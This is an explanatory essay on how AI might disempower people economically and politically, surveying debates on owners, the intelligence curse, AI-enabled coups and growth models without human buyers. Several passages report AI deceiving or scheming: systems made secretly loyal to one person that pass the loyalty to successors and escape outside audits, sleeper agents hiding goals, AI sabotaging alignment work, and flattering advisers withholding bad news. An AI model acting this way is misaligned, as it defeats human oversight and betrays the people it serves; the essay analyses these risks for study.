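Shulman joined the discussion to argue that governments wouldn't let the boards' race run its course. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together accounted for over $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion in 2021, and China for over $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about what was coming, leaders would learn that the race was about to kill them. He thinks a bargain is feasible because few governments would need to agree to it.

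Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance this century of a race in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. He later gave a much higher estimate for industrial dehumanization. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

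Another commenter described a scenario in which nobody knowingly takes such a risk. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems commit to automatic retaliation, believing that this is safe, and a war starts too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman doubted that leaders would irrevocably delegate so much to systems so bad at forecasting war. The commenter was less sure, because leaders who had seen the systems excel at other things might assume that they could forecast war well too.

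### Shareholders without wages

The argument resumed in 2025, after Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the comments on their paper, one reader asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The reader argued that companies today mostly do what benefits their owners, even though few owners follow what they do. If AI systems ran the companies, the reader said, shareholders would still get most of the surplus and could spend it on whatever they wanted, whether art or happy lizards. The reader also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods.

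*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops this case. It accepts that people will stop earning wages. But if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between them may push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax it at over 50% and give the money to people.

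The post also answers Critch's impatient board. An owner can let AI systems make as much money as possible without supervision and still own the money. Competition might push her to stop checking on the systems, but not obviously to give up her property. This holds only if the systems stay loyal when nobody is watching, which is what Christiano means by aligned.

For everyone to lose power, the people running a few leading states and AI companies would have to lose it too. According to the post, this is unlikely because truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them make deals. The post gives a rough guess, made after a couple of days' thought, that total disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is little comfort to most people, since the post also predicts that only a small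 fraction of humans will own significant capital.

Partial alignment may not last either. While society drifted, millions of AI systems could be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. They would make further progress if they were reasonably well aligned. Otherwise, they might sabotage the work, which is the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

The post then tries to make the strongest case for the opposing story. In that story, companies find that customers prefer AI that flatters them, so they stop selling AI that tells hard truths, and eventually they deceive themselves too. The few people who still want the truth own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote. The author found this story more convincing than expected, but still not very likely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other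 subjects.

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, and that people who live only on dividends and benefits depend on the state more than before. The post's author asked why, since wages also need a working state. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This reply shows that ownership without work is more fragile, though it doesn't show that anyone will take the property away.

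Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power will keep real control. British customs officers have collected money in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings decided what to charge and could spend the proceeds, but today's king can't. In the same way, a government's AI systems might serve the government as an institution, while ministers approved whatever it produced. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power so quietly. Charles I was beheaded after defying Parliament, and James II was overthrown. If so, the comparison suggests an open struggle, which people would at least notice.

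Commenters on the post also discussed whether people could invest in the growth. A co-author noted that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. But another commenter pointed out that the same rules would keep out most AI systems. The rules would favour well-connected people over everyone else, but would not give machines an advantage over humans.

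### What happened to the aristocracy

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks owning everything at the start wouldn't be enough to stay in charge. His example is Europe's landowning aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution it held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories, railways and canals needed huge investments, so it should have been in a perfect position. Yet within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor player, violently in some places and peacefully in others.

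Millidge gives several reasons why landowners missed out on much of the gain from industrialisation. Land had been the main form of capital, but most of the growth came from factories and railways. Investing across the whole economy wouldn't have solved this, because many of the fastest-growing firms were new and needed few outside investors. A mill owner could start with a small loan and expand out of profits. Landlords also knew what a field of wheat would yield but not what a cotton mill would earn, so they couldn't charge industrialists all that a site was worth to them, and the industrialists kept the difference. AI agents that run their own businesses could build up capital in the same way.

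Even small losses add up if owners never recover them. If 1% of the owners' share passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the owners have about half their original share left after 69 rounds. If half their share passes to newcomers each round, they have less than 1% of it left after seven. Millidge thinks that incumbents have historically kept less than half of the new value. Managers also know much more than investors about the firms they run, so owners could lose control well before they lost their shares.

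Millidge expects relative disempowerment rather than poverty, with large gains for people who invest well. He also thinks political power on Earth will probably outlast economic power, and that welfare states will pass on some of the surplus.

Some readers replied that the heirs of the nobility are still rich on average. Others pointed out that this counts only the survivors, leaving out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. One cited figures that put nobles at roughly 2% of Europeans in the eighteenth century. Even a twentieth of that share would be over 700,000 people today. The same reader doubted that most of today's few British nobles live off rents from land.

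A better reply is that industrialists weren't aligned with the aristocrats and kept their profits because they wanted them. One commenter argues that if alignment is solved without making AI less competitive, the right comparison is an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had that share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. The owners' share would then shrink much more slowly. The aristocrats also lost their wealth to other people, so the history shows only that one class of owners can lose its place. Millidge needs to show that humanity as a whole could lose its share, which would require the newcomers to be AI systems that keep what they earn or organisations that no person effectively owns. He sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people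 or a gradual increase in autonomy.

### What each side has to assume

The argument that owners will stay in charge depends on AI systems that stay loyal to particular people without constant checking and are nearly as fast as less loyal ones. It also depends on courts and tax offices that keep working once most people have no labour to withhold, and on people wanting the truth from their advisers. Critics point out that leaders already choose bad advisers, and that an AI system that respects its owner's wishes may withhold bad news if she doesn't want to hear it.

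The pessimists can accept all of that and still be right, but only if keeping people in charge is a handicap that is either permanent or crippling at the start. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines two competing groups, one of which insists on keeping its humans in charge, and only the stronger group survives the week. A critic asks why both can't survive, and expects keeping humans in charge to cause a single early loss rather than a permanent drag. If the critic is right, owners can fall behind without being pushed out, unless there is conquest or a bidding war. The pessimists also have to explain who or what keeps the wealth once people don't. Misaligned AI would be one answer, but then the underlying problem would be misalignment, as Christiano and Kosoy argue.

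Someone who owns nothing gains little under either set of assumptions. Even if AI managers stay loyal to owners, she receives no dividends, so she depends on voters to tax the people who do.

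## Two other views: rule by a few people, and a drive to grow that is older than AI

Someone who owns no part of an automated economy would depend on the owners' taxes or generosity. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that she can't count on either. They expect firms and states to still answer to people, but to very few.

### Why invest in everyone else?

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten a leader's hold on power. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because an unhappy programmer could leave for a competitor.

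AI that does the work removes the first reason. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect citizens whose work the rulers don't need. (The record of oil states is more mixed than the name suggests.)

Drago and Laine expect the change to start in large office-based firms, which will stop hiring junior staff because that saves money without anyone losing a job. Managers then use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs. As AI improves, it takes over the work of middle managers and then of everyone below the top executives. In a few firms, the board replaces the executives as well. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative, and they think taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. But even a firm with no staff would have owners,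 who would get richer.

Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will always want a human teacher, but they doubt that anyone would pay for one. Parents without wages couldn't, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would gain nothing by educating workers whom nobody will hire. Cafés would close as their customers lost their incomes, while landlords and power companies would do better than ever, because the owners of AI need land and electricity.

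Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If other states came to rely on AI companies to that extent, the curse would be taking hold. But this warning sign is ambiguous, because corporate taxes would also rise if voters succeeded in taxing the owners of AI and sharing the money.

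Even in this account's good outcomes, society is static, because money could buy superhuman work in any field and a talented person without capital could no longer overtake a rich one. The best case is like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but importance comes from family connections, such as an uncle who worked at OpenAI.

Those in power may look after people even when they have an incentive to neglect them. Drago and Laine give two other reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries: Enlightenment ideas about individuals, and enough wealth and technology to help the poor without going bankrupt. AI would add to the wealth, though its effect on the ideas is hard to predict. As looking after everyone gets cheaper, it also takes less goodwill. But the argument applies even to rulers who aren't cruel, because citizens would have little to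 bargain with if those rulers stopped being generous.

### A coup that needs no soldiers

Citizens without jobs could still threaten a leader. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, explains how AI could also remove that threat. Even dictators depend on people who can refuse orders, but AI systems that replaced soldiers, officials and workers might all obey one person.

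This could happen openly, if a head of state insisted that military robots put his orders first, whatever the law said. It could also happen in secret, if the head of an AI company had its AI systems train their successors to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army. As a proof of concept, researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A few people might also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into the army's robots. They might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

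In the report's fictional example, the United States puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers can't detect this loyalty because the project is so far ahead of them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Labour strikes might not force such a ruler out, and he could eventually replace his supporters with AI too.

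The report recommends putting safeguards in place before AI can help with a coup, including audits for hidden loyalties, tighter security and government oversight. It argues that even powerful people should want these safeguards, because none of them knows who would end up in charge. A commenter on the report's summary suggests that leaders who fear a coup might instead put their own allies in charge of AI companies and race harder against other countries. Leaders who think they're winning have the least reason to accept safeguards, so agreement would probably be easier before anyone has a clear lead.

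Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely instead of concentrating it in one national project, and Reeves's career illustrates why. But wide access could also help someone start a pandemic, so they would invest in defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for pathogens. They also expect that a disaster would make centralised control much easier to impose.

### Does anyone stay in command?

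The view that a few people will rule differs from the view that growth will stop depending on people, because someone still gives the orders. If Reeves changed his mind, he could feed everyone or hold an election. Replacing him with a kinder person would change the result, so it depends on who rules rather than on the structure of the system.

It could become structural if several such rulers had to compete. Drago and Laine cite a 2024 study by McInnes and colleagues, *Anarchy as Architect*, which argues that states can organise themselves only in ways that let them survive against other states. Bronze made very effective weapons but was scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite dominated the battlefield and held power. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread out, and economic inequality fell.

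AI could work like bronze. A ruler who spent heavily on his citizens, or insisted on approving every decision himself, might fall behind one who did neither. He would face the same choice as the boards in Critch's story, which stopped supervising their AI chief executives because the meetings caused delays. Drago and Laine expect several competing powers rather than one. They think people will probably control the AI economy "at least for a while", and that much of it could eventually run in loops without human consumers.

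If such a ruler were rich enough, he could support his citizens and hardly slow down, like the firm that paid out 1% of its earnings. Personal supervision could slow him down more, so he might lose control before he stopped supporting them.

Wealth wouldn't necessarily end the competition either. Drago and Laine accept that abundance could soften it, but point out that geopolitical tensions have risen at a time of record wealth. They also doubt that AI will give rivals new ways to cooperate before it replaces workers.

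A single ruler who had beaten all his rivals wouldn't face this pressure, though nobody could remove him if he became corrupt. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks a coup in a country with a big lead in AI would probably produce such a ruler, because the country could soon end the international race. The commenter grants that this argument fails if the race is very tight. In that case, rule by a few could turn into something like Critch's production web.

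### Can rulers check their own AI?

Reeves may be less in charge than he thinks. Most people would oppose his coup, so he can't easily ask them to check the AI systems that carry it out. One argument in the same discussion is that a coup leader would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. In the story, an AI adviser suggested the secret loyalties, and AI systems built them into their successors. By the time the robots reach the White House, Reeves has no independent way of knowing who they obey.

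If the systems did hand a leader power, that would be some evidence that alignment had worked. But misaligned systems might go on using a human leader while he was useful, for example in dealing with other countries, and he might believe he was in charge. In that case, he could learn very little from a successful coup about whether the systems were aligned with him.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rule through AI, and it gives them a selfish reason to want independent checks. It doesn't help anyone else much, because citizens would lose their influence whether Reeves or his AI systems gave the orders. The problem also goes away if alignment works well. The view that owners and voters will stay in charge relies on AI that faithfully obeys its principal, which a dictator would need too.

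### Agents that people built before AI

Reeves is a person, but some writers think that firms and states are artificial agents, and that people handed much of the world to them long ago.

Worries about machines taking over are older than computers. A chronology in Pueyo's *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) begins in 1863 with a writer called Cellarius, who thought people might one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. It also lists Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), who warned in 1961 that AI could have catastrophic results. Later writers applied the idea to organisations. In a 2017 essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared companies that pursue growth regardless of the consequences with the runaway AI that technologists fear. The political theorist David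 Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), treats states and corporations as artificial agents that people created long before AI.

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, starts from a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A company perceives by collecting sales figures and complaints, and it acts by hiring, buying and suing. It keeps its knowledge in databases and in the heads of its staff, and it makes many decisions through set procedures. Kuipers's example is Apple, which could not have fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 if the two had been the same agent.

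Apple's senior managers did the firing. Kuipers compares the politics among them to the competition between signals in a brain, which ends in a single decision. The example shows that control of a large organisation needn't belong to any one member, as with the three directors who built a factory that none of them wanted. It doesn't prove that Apple had wishes of its own, and Kuipers doubts that a corporation can be conscious.

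On this account a company gets its aims from selection. Companies don't die of old age, so their wealth can compound for longer than a person's, and the survivors are the ones that gather and protect it. Kuipers argues that even "increasing shareholder value" really means adding to the company's assets, and that a company has to persuade its shareholders to leave their money where it is. Christiano asked at which decision a firm would stop benefiting its owners. Kuipers's point suggests one answer: the owners might keep deciding not to ask for their money. (He overstates the danger of shareholders selling up, since selling shares to someone else takes nothing out of the company.)

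Kuipers also imagined a financial company with no workers or shareholders. In his gloomiest picture, people live under corporations as chickens and dairy cows live under farmers, in no danger of dying out but not in charge. He doesn't think this is inevitable. He reads American law as letting directors consider employees and the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests, and he thinks responsible firms may outlast short-sighted ones. He repeats the story that Henry Ford paid his workers several times the going wage so that they could afford his cars, though that strategy only makes sense if the customers are people who earn wages.

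### What competition squeezes out

Pueyo, who works on ecology and economics in Barcelona, asks what would happen if superintelligent AI served firms perfectly and governments left markets alone. As with the two coffee roasters, competition favours the firms that keep most of their earnings, whatever their managers intend. He writes the earnings that all firms together keep as

*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

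Here *F* is the value of what firms produce, *L* is the labour they use, *w* is the wage, and *K* is their capital, including intelligent machines. For each unit of capital, firms pay households *i* in dividends and interest and lose *δ* to wear and tear. The net tax they pay is *g*.

People get money from firms through wages, through dividends and interest, and through taxes that governments spend on them. Suppose firms produce goods worth $100 billion. They spend $55 billion on wages, $15 billion on dividends and interest, $10 billion on taxes and $15 billion on replacing worn-out machines, and keep $5 billion. If competition drove wages, dividends, interest and taxes to zero, firms would keep $85 billion. They would be one another's only customers, spending $15 billion on replacements and $85 billion on expansion. Total spending would still equal the $100 billion of output without human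 buyers, though that doesn't show that real factories could run this way. Pueyo says such demand would serve no purpose.

He doesn't assume that human work would disappear. People might remain the cheaper choice for simple jobs, because human bodies are made of common materials that nature recycles, while most machines need scarce ones. But AI-driven advertising could make people so eager to spend and to work that wages fell to the minimum needed to survive. Dividends would be vulnerable too. A firm that pays households has less to invest than a nonprofit or a firm owned by other firms, so it would probably lose out to them.

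Pueyo compares human shareholders to parasites living off a more capable host. Parasites in nature often die young but survive as a group by breeding fast, and shareholders have no equivalent strategy. The comparison fails if the firm's AI works for its owners, as Christiano assumes, but in Pueyo's account the AI works for the firm's growth. He also thinks investors are becoming redundant, because automated systems accounted for half to two-thirds of American share trading by the mid-2010s, but a trading program can have an owner who keeps the gains.

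If Pueyo is right, the rich and powerful will lose their position along with everyone else. He finds this hopeful because it gives them a reason to support reform. In Drago and Laine's account, the powerful would do very well, at least at first, so they would have much less reason to support it.

Pueyo proposes degrowth, meaning a smaller economy that shares more and consumes less. He doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough, because governments might be unable to control a mass of firms evolving in undesirable ways. He would rather change what makes firms successful. In one scheme he thinks worth considering, firms report how well they treat people and the environment, and customers and governments favour those with good records, so paying good wages could bring a firm more business.

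### Aligning the economy first

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) build on Pueyo's argument. They think AI alignment is also an economic problem, because if an economy isn't aligned with human wellbeing and environmental sustainability, the AI systems developed in it probably won't be either.

O'Neill and colleagues want AI to satisfice, which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one of them to an extreme. For example, an AI system managing a river might have to provide enough drinking water, enough irrigation and enough flow for the fish. One that maximised crop sales might drain the river. They would set such targets with a framework called the Doughnut, whose inner ring marks minimum social standards and outer ring marks environmental limits.

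They also propose limiting how much energy data centres use, and suggest turning the main AI laboratories into nonprofits or developing AI through an international institution. They would prioritise tools that help people solve specific problems over agents that act on their own.

O'Neill and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that developing advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. A company can grow by selling an AI that reads X-rays, without training that AI to pursue growth, and they cite no experiment in which an AI took on its company's goal. Their argument works better as a claim about how AI is used, since companies that want to grow strongly influence what AI does and how fast it spreads.

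Energy caps also face the problem of newcomers, because a country without caps could attract the data centres. O'Neill and colleagues want to govern AI as a global commons, which might solve this if nearly every country joined. Drago and Laine, who don't trust any single body to control advanced AI, might well ask who would run the international institution governing it.

### Growth has been good for people so far

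People have lived with growing firms and states for centuries, and on the whole their lives have improved. Drago and Laine write that competitiveness today is "remarkably correlated" with freedom, education and prosperity. This suggests that a drive to grow isn't enough on its own to make people worse off.

O'Neill and colleagues would answer that growth has done plenty of harm. They report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, the limits within which it can develop safely on Earth, and that billions of people can't meet their essential needs. The first finding is better evidence of harm from growth than the second, because people were poor long before modern growth.

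But this good record comes entirely from a time when growth depended on people, so it is weak evidence of what the same drive would do once growth no longer did. Those who think the drive is old therefore still need something like the loss of that dependence to explain why most people would become worse off now. They don't need to explain how AI would acquire its own drive to grow, though, if the firms and states that use AI already have one.

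The four views compare as follows:

| View | Who commands | What fails | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth will stop depending on people | Nobody, in the end | Firms and states stop needing people, who then lose their influence | Rules that bind every competitor, including newcomers |
| Owners and voters will stay in charge | Owners and voters, through loyal AI | Nothing, unless AI disobeys its owners or the state stops enforcing property and taxes | Better alignment, secure property, and taxes that share the profits |
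| A few people will rule | Whoever controls the most capable AI | Rulers stop needing other people's work and cooperation | Wider access to AI, stronger democracy, and audits for hidden loyalties |
| The drive to grow is older than AI | Firms and states, as agents with their own aims | Economic success stops going together with human welfare | Changing what the economy rewards, and capping resource use |

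## Can an economy grow without human workers or buyers?

Pueyo's accounts balance even when firms are one another's only customers. Many people would still expect such an economy to collapse, because workers are also customers. A company that replaces its staff saves on wages, but if every company does this, hardly anyone can afford what the companies produce.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this objection with identical firms that sell to the same market. Suppose, using the paper's illustrative proportions, that a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do his job for $30, so a firm that replaces him saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of his lost pay from another job or from benefits. He would have spent half of the other $70 on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market, the firm that dismissed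 him loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its competitors lose the rest.

Each job is harder to automate than the last, and a firm stops when the added difficulty cancels out the gain. Let *s* be the saving per job automated, *ℓ* the sales the industry loses per job automated, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which the difficulty grows. Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs. Firms deciding together would choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, because they would count the whole industry's lost sales. If *s* is 70, *ℓ* is 35 and *N* is very large, the shares are about 70/*k* and 35/*k*, so competing firms automate twice as much as would be best for their owners. Foreseeing this doesn't change what firms do, because automating is profitable for each one whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation would change this incentive but a basic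 income wouldn't.

Their main model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) relaxes a similar assumption for a local economy. It finds that owners' spending changes the strength of the effect but, under fairly general conditions, doesn't eliminate it if workers spend at least as large a share of their income locally as owners do. The effect could disappear if displaced workers quickly found other local jobs.

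Neither model shows production ending for lack of buyers, because money that leaves one industry or region can be spent in another. If the owner who saves $70 spends it on a machine, the machine's maker gains a customer.

The objection is more serious if owners don't spend the money at all, because then nothing makes up for the lost consumer spending and the economy goes into a slump. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a spiral in which lower wages reduce demand, firms with shrinking margins automate faster, and wages fall again. It calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that circulates through fewer and fewer wage earners. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) rules out such a slump by assuming that the economy always produces as much as it can, and acknowledges that this leaves out arguably the most feared outcome.

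So a slump could well interrupt automation, but it would happen because owners had stopped buying things, which could be robots as easily as groceries.

### Goods that make goods

An economy can in principle grow by turning its products into more products. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) worked out how fast such an economy can grow, using a model he first presented in 1932. The model consists of processes that each use up some goods and produce others. These processes can be circular, with one good helping to make a second that helps to make the first. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) points out that the model doesn't distinguish between producers and consumers. The model treats workers' food as an input, like fuel for a lorry, and everything beyond such necessities goes back into production. Its economy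 can grow without any other buyers.

A small example shows how an economy can grow with robots in place of workers. In one year a robot can either make 2 tonnes of steel or build one new robot from 2 tonnes already in stock. Robots don't wear out. People may take a share *c* of the steel for themselves.

Suppose there are *R* robots and their number multiplies by *α* each year.

1. To reach *αR* robots next year, (*α* − 1)*R* of them must spend this year building.
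2. The other (2 − *α*)*R* make 2(2 − *α*)*R* tonnes of steel. After people take their share, 2(1 − *c*)(2 − *α*)*R* tonnes remain.
3. Next year there will be *α* times as many builders, and they will need 2*α*(*α* − 1)*R* tonnes.

Setting the steel that remains equal to the steel the builders need gives

*α*(*α* − 1) = (1 − *c*)(2 − *α*)

If people take nothing, this reduces to *α*² = 2, so *α* is about 1.414 and the economy grows by 41.4% a year. With 1,000 robots, about 414 build and 586 make steel. The table shows what happens when people take some.

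| Share of steel people take | Growth per year | Robots after 10 years | People's steel in year 1 | People's steel in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 32,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth | 39.3% | 27,400 | 121 tonnes | 3,330 tonnes |
| Half | 28.1% | 11,900 | 719 tonnes | 8,540 tonnes |
| All | 0% | 1,000 | 2,000 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |

Growth is fastest when people get nothing, but if they take a tenth of the steel, growth falls by only about two percentage points. This fits Christiano's argument that firms could support people and still keep up.

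The result depends on strong assumptions. Von Neumann assumed constant returns, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output, and he let natural resources and labour expand without limit. Growth also requires the machines to produce more than they use up. If half of 1,000 robots broke down every year, the economy would stand still, with 500 robots building 500 replacements and the other 500 making the steel for the next year's replacements. Von Neumann also allowed for economies that shrink.

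A single part that the robots can't make could limit growth just as severely. Suppose each new robot also needs a chip from a factory that people run, and the factory can supply only 400 chips a year. A stock of 1,000 robots could still grow by 40% in a year, but a stock of 10,000 could grow by only 4%. A closed production loop of real machines therefore depends more on what the machines can make and repair than on whether anyone wants to buy the steel.

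### Wages before the last job goes

Von Neumann assumed the economy could hire as many workers as it wanted at subsistence pay, so his model can't show how wages change as machines take over. Korinek and Suh model that change in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computing power each one takes. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

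Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which makes the tasks that still need people more valuable, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Adding machines raises wages as long as it makes labour scarce relative to capital, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do roughly four-fifths of all tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do ten-elevenths.

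In Korinek and Suh's model, if human tasks have some maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. In the main simulation, machines reach the maximum after 20 years, wages collapse before then, and the economy then grows by 18% a year. If there is no maximum, wages can keep rising forever, provided that automation is slow enough. In their business-as-usual scenario, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace.

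The 18% comes directly from the numbers that Korinek and Suh put in. Once machines can do everything, growth settles at

(*A* − *ρ* − *δ*)/*η* = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18

Here *A* is the yearly output from each unit of capital, *ρ* measures impatience, *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out, and *η* measures how reluctant people are to put off consumption. With the same numbers, people save 56% of output and consume 44%. If they consumed nothing, capital would grow by 40% a year.

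The model's economy is not a closed loop, because a single household, representing everyone, still owns all the capital, and its consumption also grows by 18% a year. Growth still serves people, even though labour has become almost worthless as a source of income. The model leaves out people who own no capital, who would have only their collapsed wages.

Scarce materials can stop growth without protecting workers' wages. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model, capital eventually stops growing and wages collapse, even if some tasks always remain for people. In a simulation where minerals earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, although automation is no faster than in the business-as-usual scenario.

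### When nobody would be missed

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks what happens if computing power can do all the work an economy needs. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, crafts and even academic economics may be supplementary.

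He assumes that every kind of valuable work, including therapy and physical work (done through machines), can be done with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes constant returns, and markets that pay each worker and each computer what it adds to output. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and the economy then grows as fast as its supply of compute.

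People can still have jobs, but nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the compute needed to replace her. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. If the economy also has 100 units of machine compute, workers receive half of all income, but their share falls to 1% once it has 9,900 units. Labour's share of income tends to zero as machine compute grows, even though wages may not fall at all.

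Restrepo's figures also suggest how far off this could be. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, citing a 2023 estimate, and each human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. The combined capacity of 8 billion brains would then be 8,000 to 8 million times that of the world's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would catch up in about 13 to 23 years. The comparison is crude because AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain does for the same job.

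Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AI. If they didn't, they could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so employers would have to pay them at least as much as they earned before. But a zone without AI needs land, and automated firms might outbid its residents for it. He concedes that the argument fails if anything besides compute and skill is scarce, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

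Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt this good news for workers because great inequality could give the owners of AI enough political power that markets stop paying workers what they contribute. The paper's authors also think Restrepo's argument requires AI to replace materials and space as well as labour, since rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do.

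In one respect they make the closed loop easier to imagine. For growth, machines would only need to do some set of tasks that can expand forever without the rest. They think AI could never fully replace athletes, for example, because people watch sport to see other people struggle, but growth wouldn't require it to.

The two models differ on how fast growth could get. Korinek and Suh find that if machines also do enough of the research, output can in theory reach infinity in a finite time. Restrepo finds faster growth but no explosion. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the supply of machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, higher output pays for more capital, which does more research. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so a richer economy doesn't build computers any faster. Thompson and colleagues would prefer a model that explains where the compute comes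 from. None of this work predicts when machines will be able to do everything, because the modellers assume the pace of automation.

### Who would pay for it?

In the robot economy, each firm buys what it needs to make something it can sell. A robot can spend a year making 2 tonnes of steel or using 2 tonnes to build another robot. Both activities return 41.4% a year when a robot costs about 4.83 tonnes of steel. Von Neumann proved that the return always equals the growth rate in his model. An investor with no use for steel could put in $1,000 and, if prices held, have a claim worth $32,000 ten years later. That return could be reason enough to invest, though Alexander thought nobody would fund a pointless loop of robot companies.

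He may still want to spend the money one day. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes turnpike theorems, which show that the best path for an economy is nearly the same as the path of fastest growth. They are named after motorways because a driver on a long trip does best to join the motorway, stay on it for most of the way and leave near the end. Similarly, people who wanted as much as possible in 50 years' time might reinvest almost everything until then. From outside, their economy would look much like one that had stopped serving anybody.

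Others might keep paying because they have more income than they want to spend. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes a foreign owner who can use his profits only to buy more assets in the country, and he ends up owning all its capital. That result depends on leaving out foreign trade, but very rich owners could face a milder form of the same problem. States might pay for the sake of security. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), companies build more robots than customers have ordered, to prepare to defend themselves against governments.

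AI systems could also do the buying. Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, imagines technology companies selling energy, memory and processing power to AI agents, which pay with the cryptocurrency they earn from jobs for other companies. This alone wouldn't remove the need for human buyers. If an agent rents memory to prepare a dentist's tax return, the dentist pays for that memory in the price of the return. The economy could do without human buyers only if the agent's clients, and their clients in turn, were all machines.

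Critics often reply that a sector mostly serving itself is a bubble. People produce things for somebody to use, and investors stop paying once they notice that nobody does. Rushkoff himself thinks a fierce market correction is more likely than trillions of AI customers.

This reply is convincing while the loop still needs anything from outside, because a bubble can burst when its suppliers want to be paid in something other than its own products. Suppose the robot makers buy electricity from a company whose owners want money for groceries. The robot makers can pay only if they sell something to people or persuade investors to keep lending. If the investors lose confidence, the power company goes unpaid and the robots stop. But if the robot makers owned their power stations and mines and could repair everything themselves, a fall in their share price wouldn't stop the robots.

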